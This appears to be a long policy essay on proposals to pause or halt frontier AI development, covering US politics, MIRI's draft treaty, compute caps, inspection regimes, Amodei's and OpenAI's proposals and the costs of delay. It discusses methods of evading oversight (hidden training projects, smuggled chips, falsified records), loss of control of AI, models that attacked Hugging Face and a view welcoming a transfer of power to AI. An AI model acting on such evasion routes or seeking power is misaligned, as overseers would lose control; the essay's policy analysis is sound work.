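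The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. The staff want a neutral body to apply the same rules to every company and check that they comply, so that none has to slow down alone. The demand is much weaker than a prohibition, but it comes from people who would have to carry out a slowdown and know what inspectors should look for. A government could also meet it at little expense by funding research and postponing any decision about when to use the results.

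### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, even though he had ordered an incomplete pause in August. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked her opponent over data centres and took a Senate seat from the Republicans.

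Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as "boosters" of AI. But the average Republican in Congress also leans towards supporting data centres, so a bad year for the party would have removed many boosters whatever voters thought of AI. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran also hurt Republicans.

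The new Congress will probably hold hearings before it passes any major law. Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override Trump's veto, so they need measures that some Republicans support. Newsweek found that the parties' average positions were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres. Voters' anger at data centres may therefore have made a federal law on safety tests or outside audits more likely than a federal halt to construction. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer expects a law on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it.

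In a column summarised by Newsroom America, Casey Newton recalls that Congress also promised to regulate social media after the 2016 election. It never passed a meaningful law, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. If Congress stalls again, the states will probably act first. The Cato Institute notes that state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions. A law from one large state can change how a company operates everywhere.

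### What stands in the way

Trump is the most obvious obstacle, but the industry's own influence will outlast his term. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states and localities from enforcing rules on AI for ten years. This would also have blocked local limits on data centres, according to the Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*. The Senate removed the provision before the bill became law. Leading the Future, a group formed to elect candidates friendly to AI, then started with more than $100 million, including $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered. Anthropic, however, gave at least $20 million to a rival group that wants more regulation.

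This result suggests that political spending by the AI industry works poorly once voters are paying attention. It may work better while a bill is being drafted, when few voters follow the details. The industry is also changing its message, and OpenAI reportedly wants people to call data centres "AI compute campuses".

Rivalry with China matters little when a town council rejects one building, but much more when Congress considers a national halt. Opponents of a halt can then argue that America would lose its lead, and most people in the CBS survey thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. The staff letter asked for international tools partly for this reason. Opposition to a proposal is therefore likely to grow the closer it comes to stopping development.

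People who use AI would also have more to lose. A local ban doesn't affect their software, but a long national shortage of compute could make it slower and more expensive. *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026) quotes Jay Neveloff, a property lawyer who argues that everyone who uses AI depends on data centres and that any safety concern "is easily addressed without a moratorium". He has a professional interest in construction, but he is right that most local complaints have cheaper remedies than a ban.

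### Limits on use and limits on development

A company can settle many everyday complaints about data centres with money. Paying 10,000 nearby households $1,000 a year each to make up for noise and higher bills would cost a developer $10 million a year, which is trivial compared with the $165 billion for Project Jupiter. If the developer also brings its own power and recycles its water, farmers and environmental groups may no longer have much reason to work together. New York and Texas are writing rules or collecting facts that would let construction resume on such terms, resulting in cleaner data centres and more compute.

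Other social harms also tend to produce limits on use. Parents who worry about chatbots want age checks, and victims of faked images want companies to block or remove the images. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also leans toward limits on use, though its sponsors want to slow development. Under the bill, Congress must require approval of AI products before their release to end the moratorium, but it need not restrict training or companies' internal use of unreleased models.

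Limits on use can still slow development indirectly. A developer that can't sell a new model for a year has less money for the next, and investors may demand stronger evidence that its products will win approval. But a company with large cash reserves could keep developing models, and one close to automating its own research might earn more by using the model in secret than by selling it.

A halt to development has to cover training, or the use of new models to build better ones. Sanders shifted his focus from data centre construction to training in September with his bill to ban superintelligence, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to models that no customer has used. Both proposals depend more on fears about control of AI than on complaints about water or electricity. Opponents of data centres have shown they can win elections, but nobody has yet asked them to vote on a training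 ban.

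## Making a halt hold across companies and countries

A ban on training in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, and a company that stops alone has the same problem. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

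MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates how long other developers would take to catch up if only some countries paused. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. That time could be valuable for safety research, but at the end of it a developer that had chosen not to pause would have the lead.

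### A two-player example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to halt or race. The numbers show how much each values the result, with A's first.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, even though they would get 3 each if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

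Now suppose the two agree to halt, and a developer caught cheating loses 2. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, which is less than 3 only if *p* is greater than one half. The agreement therefore fails with a 40% chance of detection, when cheating is worth 3.2, and holds with a 60% chance, when it is worth 2.8. A harsher penalty allows weaker inspections. If a cheat lost 5, any chance of detection above 20% would be enough. But the penalty has to come early enough to matter, because a country that had secretly built a superintelligence might not care about sanctions.

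It also remains stable for both developers to race. When both race, neither faces a penalty because there is no agreement to break, and a developer that stops alone reduces its payoff from 1 to 0. Inspections can therefore sustain a halt but cannot start one. The developers have to stop at the same time, for instance under a treaty that takes effect only once every leading country has signed it.

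The example assumes that racing alone is the best result. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its makers' control would value racing alone much less. If it valued that result at 2, it would halt without any threat of punishment, provided it expected the other side to halt too. Inspections would then reassure each side that the other was halting. Changing what officials believe about misalignment could help a treaty as much as better inspections.

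Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is an objection to halting unilaterally. Zvi thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make this worry manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would not, his real objection is to any halt, and a treaty with China would not resolve it.

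Real agreements would involve more than two parties, which makes them more fragile. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten would comply is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### What MIRI's draft would control

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. It would restrict training runs by the total number of operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
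|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. It would rule out training new models as large as some that anyone could already download in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), though people could go on using existing models. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

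Chips are easier to count than training runs. The draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an optimistic round figure, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone who stayed within the limit could therefore do only a little unmonitored training.

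Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Their intelligence and police agencies would compare sales records with compulsory reports from owners, look for unusual power use, inspect suspicious sites at short notice and listen to whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track, because few companies can make them. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, at first through continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could do some of the checking, so governments could inspect less often and permit more uses.

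The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade the inspections, because better methods can make a small training run as useful as a large one. Research would be much harder to check than the number of chips in a building, since a researcher can work out a better training method on paper. Inspectors would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers, and two honest inspectors might disagree about whether a paper on statistics breaks the rules.

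The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join. MIRI's researchers want the council to be small so that it can change the rules quickly. Members could impose export controls, sanctions and visa bans on a country that refused to join, and would disrupt its superintelligence projects if necessary. Disrupting those projects would be by far the most dangerous of these measures to use against a country with nuclear weapons.

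The halt would last until researchers solved the critical problems of alignment, which could take decades. MIRI's researchers believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but they acknowledge that the political will did not exist. They also warn that progress in AI could make the plan less effective, and developers have since had another year to improve their methods and install more chips.

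### Plan A and undeclared chips

The AI Futures Project published a proposal, "Plan A", in July 2026, with a schedule that runs to 2040 and claims about how much of the world's compute could be declared. To declare their compute, countries list their chips and let others check the list. This is less demanding than handing over every chip, but an agreement of that length would depend on how much compute went undeclared.

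Even a small undeclared share could matter. Suppose the world had chips equivalent to 20 million H100s and countries declared 99% of them. If someone gathered the remaining 200,000 in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the House bill's threshold, in about six days at the speed assumed above. If the chips were scattered among thousands of owners in different countries, nobody could easily use them together. To judge whether a declaration is good enough, inspectors would therefore need to know not only the percentage declared but also how many chips any one government or company could have hidden, and whether it could connect them.

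The stock of undeclared chips would also have to stay small for years. A country might declare all its chips in 2027 and then build a secret factory to make more. But chips wear out, so stocks hidden before the agreement would gradually lose their value unless the owner could replace them.

### Powers the American government already has

The United States could not easily carry out such an agreement under current law. Several statutes give the president or federal agencies some power over AI companies, but Congress wrote none of them to stop model training.

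| Law | What officials might try | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require licences before a developer shares a model or technical knowledge with foreigners, including foreign staff | Training by Americans for American customers is not an export |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Demand information about training runs, or direct chips to other work | Congress meant it to increase production for defence, not to shut down an industry |
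| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Declare an emergency and block dealings with foreign companies | The threat has to come largely from abroad |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Sue a developer for practices that unfairly injure consumers | Cases can take years, and an unreleased model has no consumers |

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline for everyone. That case shows that export controls can block domestic use when a company can't separate its foreign users from its domestic ones. It leaves open whether officials could stop a company from training a model on its own computers.

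A developer that challenged a general halt could cite strong precedents. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In 2022 it ruled in a climate case that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. A halt to frontier AI would be such a decision. Researchers might also argue that a ban on publishing their work violated their freedom of speech.

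An emergency order could still stop training for a while, because a company with government contracts might obey while its lawyers prepared to challenge it in court. A halt meant to last for years would need a new law.

### Amodei's proposals for a new law

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a law that would apply to frontier companies but not smaller ones. It goes further than the proposal he made earlier that year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared AI models to aircraft and asked for a government power to block their deployment. Officials could have used that power only against four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

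The November outline would also let regulators block training and a company's internal use of a model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would close the gap left by rules that cover only products. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and supervise it as examiners supervise banks.

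Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on compute. A regulator would block a model that passed a certain level of ability unless the developer's safety measures had improved to match. This avoids punishing a company for a large but harmless training run, and it could catch a small run that produced a dangerous model. However, officials may not know what a model can do until it exists, while they can count operations before training starts. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for the thresholds.

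The most specific proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would slow development by a larger proportion as AI made the work faster. Suppose a company needs 120 days to produce each model and depends on the previous model's help from the first day. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, 1.75 times as long. If AI later cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days, four times as long.

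Companies could weaken the rule by releasing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and claiming that none was "much more capable". They could also label ordinary research as safety work, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful. Evaluators inside the company would have the best chance of noticing either tactic.

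Outside evaluators have had incomplete access so far. TechCrunch, cited by Diario TI, reported that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's rate of capability progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because Anthropic used its own AI. TechCrunch also reported that the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Zvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could make them hard to game. Anthropic already has one safety document for a California law and another that describes its own policy.

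Anthropic's lobbying has also raised doubts about what the company would accept. Amodei now says a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. But a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, said the company lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive's essays propose.

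### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman. It suggests limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits are partly a response to misalignment, but Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Companies would agree on the limits and raise them as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. They would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was due to pass a limit.

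OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a little earlier in a post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities once the logarithm of their perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to stop at a first limit until they have achieved something concrete, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

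Davidmanheim points out that companies split text into tokens (short pieces of text) differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 91 units, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 182. Their average errors per token, which are the logarithms of their perplexities, are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second model wrongly appears much more advanced. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as both companies used the same test passages.

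Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. In the two-player example, both developers would know where to stop, but the proposal would not provide inspectors or a penalty.

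Companies might not be allowed to make such an agreement by themselves, because American competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit output. In September Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A law could exempt safety agreements, preferably with enough supervision to stop the companies from also fixing prices.

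Neither company's plan binds foreign developers. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres, while seeking cooperation on safety. That might preserve the American lead for a while, but it gives Chinese developers no reason to slow down.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference matters little for a reporting channel, but a treaty to limit superintelligence would have to define the term.

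By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

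None of this limits training. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call for coordination commits China to very little, though it sounds closer to what MIRI wants, because a government can promise human control without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

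The two countries are also still in dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

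The chip dispute could help or hurt a future halt. Export controls give the US government practice in tracking chips and something to offer in return for inspections. But they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, and a treaty that relied on tracking a few manufacturers would be harder to enforce if there were more. For now, the incident channel is the most useful step. If one government used it to admit a serious failure, the other would learn something about the danger and its rival's honesty.

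### Hidden projects and smuggled chips

One objection to a treaty is that a government could secretly keep developing AI. How well it could hide the work depends on the size of the project. The figures below assume a 100-day training run, 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, the 2025 price of an H100, and 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed | Cost of chips | Power |
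|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 120 | $3.6 million | 0.16 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | About 1,200 | $36 million | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | About 12,000 | $360 million | 16 megawatts |

The smallest project would fit in an office building. The middle one could be hidden at a factory site, where the factory's electricity use would disguise it. The largest would need as much power as about 12,000 American homes, which would make it harder to hide, though a determined government might manage it at a military base. Inspectors therefore could not reliably enforce MIRI's upper threshold against a state. That threshold is low enough to leave a margin, however, because a project could exceed it tenfold and remain well behind the largest models of 2025.

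Several weak methods of detection can add up to a strong one. If satellites, power records, chip accounts, spies and whistleblowers each had an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a project, at least one would succeed about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), which is above the one-half needed in the two-player example. But a state that can falsify its power records can probably intimidate its engineers too, so the methods would often fail together. Democracies would also find it harder than China to hide a project, so US officials might see the same treaty as unequal.

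Smuggling is a danger mainly because so many chips already exist. If a country with a million chips falsely reported 2% of them as broken, it could keep 20,000 running, more than enough for the largest project in the table. Inspectors would have to see and destroy any chips reported as broken. A developer might not need to smuggle chips if it could rent them in a country outside the agreement, which the American rule of 16 November takes into account. This is a strong reason to include countries that host large data centres from the start, even if they train no frontier models of their own.

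### Cheaper algorithms

Better training methods are a more serious threat to a long halt than smuggling. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years into a halt would achieve as much as a run 81 times larger at the start. To keep the same level of AI out of reach, the authorities would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the threshold below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring. Many university laboratories would then need approval for ordinary work.

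A research ban could prolong a halt even if some researchers evaded it. If it slowed efficiency gains to 30% a year, methods would be less than three times as efficient after four years (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9), and the limit could stay much closer to its starting level. Large experiments would stop for lack of chips, and researchers could no longer publish their results or build careers on them. But existing AI systems might help a small secret team make up for missing colleagues. The halt would last longest if it began before AI systems could do most of the research themselves, which is MIRI's reason for acting early.

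### Abuse of the power to halt

An agency that can stop a training run can also punish a company whose owner has offended the president, or protect one that has donated to the party in power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports that he also makes the familiar charge of regulatory capture. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that the outside testers would come from a small network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

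The charge about officials is not entirely fair. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and his November outline would require regulators to follow a defined administrative process. The concern about testers is stronger, because few people outside the AI safety community know how to evaluate a frontier model. Congress could require testers to disclose their funding and bar them from holding shares in the companies they examine or in those companies' competitors. It could also have one body test the models and another decide how to respond to the results.

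Officials can intervene even without a formal power to halt AI development. In June, they used an export law to disable Anthropic's models. A law written for the purpose could protect companies better than current law does by requiring written reasons, a quick hearing before a judge and an expiry date for each order.

An international agreement would carry the same risk on a larger scale. The United States and China could use their seats on the Executive Council that MIRI proposes to keep other countries from developing AI while claiming to protect them. Inspectors could also steal trade secrets, a risk that MIRI's researchers list among the plan's drawbacks. Mixed teams of inspectors and on-chip checks that reveal only how a chip is being used would reduce that danger. Smaller countries would still have to trust the United States and China, which do not trust each other. Before admitting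 inspectors, they might reasonably ask for seats on the council and a guaranteed share of permitted compute.

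## How long a halt lasts, what it costs and how it ends

A halt can expire on a fixed date or end when developers pass a safety test set by a law or treaty. It can also break down if a government defects, either by building AI in secret or by openly leaving the agreement, or if political support collapses, for instance when an election brings in leaders who never wanted the halt. Officials can also keep extending a halt until nobody expects it to end. A company that stops alone will usually have to restart once a rival catches up.

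Supporters of a halt hope for a test that would tell them when to end it, but so far they have given few details. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", but nobody has established them yet.

### Finke's rules for ending an agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how arms-control and environmental treaties end. None sets conditions that would end the whole treaty once its members met them. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

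Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China cap the compute used to train any model. A few countries outside the agreement have some ability to build frontier AI. Members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps. Finke grades the possible conditions for raising it on how well they track the real danger (accuracy), how much freedom they leave governments (sovereignty), how easily everyone can tell that members have met them, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. He ranks accuracy as the most important criterion and precedent as the least.

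| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Ease of checking | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
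| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for ending a halt but the hardest to define. A council of experts could judge it, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council. A narrow test is easier to check but can mislead. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the condition is instead a low number of incidents, someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause one. A lack of incidents with weak models is also little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

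Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap. During that time, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic damage to society. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

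Finke's model for postponing the conditions is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They adopted binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI develops too fast to delay the limits, so he would impose them at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. He wants the members to approve those conditions, because an organisation acting alone might make them too lax or too strict.

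The agreement has a withdrawal clause because a country outside it might obtain enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so four months' notice would give members time to respond. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out, since withdrawals have caused trouble before. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept that it has left.

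The cap lapses after five years unless members agree to extend it. This is a weakness, because a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and wait. If the cap stayed in place until everyone agreed to lift it, the most cautious government could block its removal. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members decide, which would reduce this problem but might alienate the countries left out.

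### What alignment researchers could do with the time

A halt on training would leave researchers free to study existing models. They could try to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, look for training methods that prevent cheating, and repeat experiments without a release date to meet. Some opponents of a pause think this work needs stronger models, and compare doing it on today's models to trying to make jet airliners safe when only propeller planes exist. Supporters reply that developers have not yet made today's models safe. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were already available to study.

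In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers first have a system capable enough to be dangerous. Researchers could then test the real system under controlled conditions and use it in their research. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects the fastest gains to last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress. He therefore favours developing such a system quickly and pausing before its full release.

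Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models whether to pause early or late. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A year's pause at the start, with the compute for capability research moved to safety, cuts that chance to 15%. Gan then assumes that safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and that half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies by the end. Under these assumptions, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Waiting for stronger models therefore gains little in this example, even when they help safety research a great deal. All the figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides,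 which nobody has measured.

During a halt, researchers could test whether a technique developed on a weak existing model still works on the strongest one available. If it repeatedly failed, they would have evidence that more time with current models would not be enough. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the step to superintelligence could be much larger than any they had tested.

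### How long an agreement can hold

Even a country that benefits from a halt may come to doubt that it can catch a cheat in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but less than six months if it cheated after two years. As this warning time shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

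In Gan's example, an agreement to halt becomes unworkable after 18.9 months because compute keeps growing. Verified safety research on both sides extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling that cost makes an agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these limits. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the exact months matter less than the effect of growing compute. An agreement that also capped the number of chips should last longer.

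### The jump when a halt ends

The same growth produces an overhang. Suppose governments stop frontier training for two years but leave research and chip production alone. Assume, for illustration, that algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chip capacity grows 2.5-fold each year.

| During a two-year halt | Gain from algorithms | Gain from chips | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing | 3² = 9 | 2.5² = 6.25 | About 56 times |
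| Governments cap chips | 9 | 1 | 9 times |
| Governments cap chips, and algorithms improve by only 30% a year | 1.3² = 1.69 | 1 | About 1.7 times |

In the first case, the first training run after the halt could achieve as much as a run 56 times larger would have when the halt began. Without a halt, developers might have reached the same point, but only after releasing weaker models whose faults people would have had time to find.

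A halt would probably slow the growth of both chip supply and algorithms, even without a cap on chips. Companies that could not train new models would order fewer chips, though they would still need some to serve customers. Researchers would also lose the large experiments they use to test new methods. Studies disagree about how much less compute would slow algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that new algorithms come from experiments that need compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which checked how many known innovations would have been possible under various compute caps, found that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithms dramatically. Caps 10 to 100 times below the 2025 frontier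 might. MIRI's proposed limit is about that low or lower, and its draft would also restrict research.

Authorities could also spread out the jump by raising the cap gradually. A 56-fold increase is just under six doublings, so doubling the cap every three months would complete it in about a year and a half. Developers would have enough chips to exceed the cap throughout, so inspectors would need to stay after the halt officially ended.

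An overhang may not always make a halt counterproductive. In Gan's work on pacing, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing about safety. This is because developers restart with more compute and so spend less time with each dangerous model before reaching the end of the period. A pause that begins after about 13 months raises the chance of catastrophe, because developers already have a dangerous model by then. But Gan assumes that the danger of an advance depends on its size, not its speed. People who fear an overhang think speed itself is dangerous, so this result does not address their concern.

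### The case against pausing

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a conversation that made a supporter of a pause more wary of one. The other speaker, Anima Labs contributor antra, agreed that AI was advancing too fast but expected a pause to make things worse.

Defection is one reason a halt might not last. An AI system is useful even in secret, unlike a weapon of mass destruction, which does little for its owner unless enemies know about it. Antra thinks nobody could regulate training for more than three or four years before someone cheated. A halt would also lead people to do research in secret. People expect to lose to the frontier companies, so few now try to compete. If those companies had to stop, money and talent would go into cheaper methods that are easier to hide because they need only megawatts of power rather than gigawatts.

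Antra also expects lobbyists and threatened industries to take over any law written in a panic. Antra considers even a 50% chance of good regulation a poor bet, because bad regulation could permanently damage the prospects for alignment. A halt presented as humans defending themselves against AI might also lead AI systems to treat humans as enemies, and that relationship would be hard to repair.

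Readers disputed each point. One guessed that authorities could track perhaps a hundred times as much compute as they would miss. Another said that companies already look for efficient methods to save money, so a halt would not suddenly make those methods attractive. On regulation, a reader preferred a committee with the right goal to a market with the wrong one, even if the committee pursued its goal less well. Others pointed out that a pause on frontier training leaves existing AI systems running, and that those systems might also have reason to fear a more powerful one, much as Salib argues.

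According to antra, a pause fails if even one of these objections is right. If each of the four had a 30% chance of being fatal and they were independent, the chance that at least one was fatal would be about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). But they are linked, because a government capable of writing a good law would also be better at catching secret projects. A halt that broke down after three years might still have allowed three years of safety research. Antra replies that other people would have spent those years building AI in secret, with less oversight.

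Part of the disagreement is about values. Antra would accept a future in which people lost power as long as life and a diversity of minds survived, and hopes for a fast transfer of power to benevolent AI systems or to humans working closely with them. Anyone who rejects that outcome has more reason to accept the risks of a halt. The post's author ended up less keen on a quick pause but wanted to keep it as an option, with legislation drafted before an emergency. No calculation supports the estimate of three or four years, but Gan's example gives an even shorter limit. Both are reasons to prefer a short, well-monitored halt to one that relies on decades of compliance.

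### What delay costs

The largest possible loss from delaying stronger models is in medicine. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most diseases and ageing. If it would have prevented all these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths. That is an upper limit, since some deaths aren't caused by disease or ageing, and the cures might not work.

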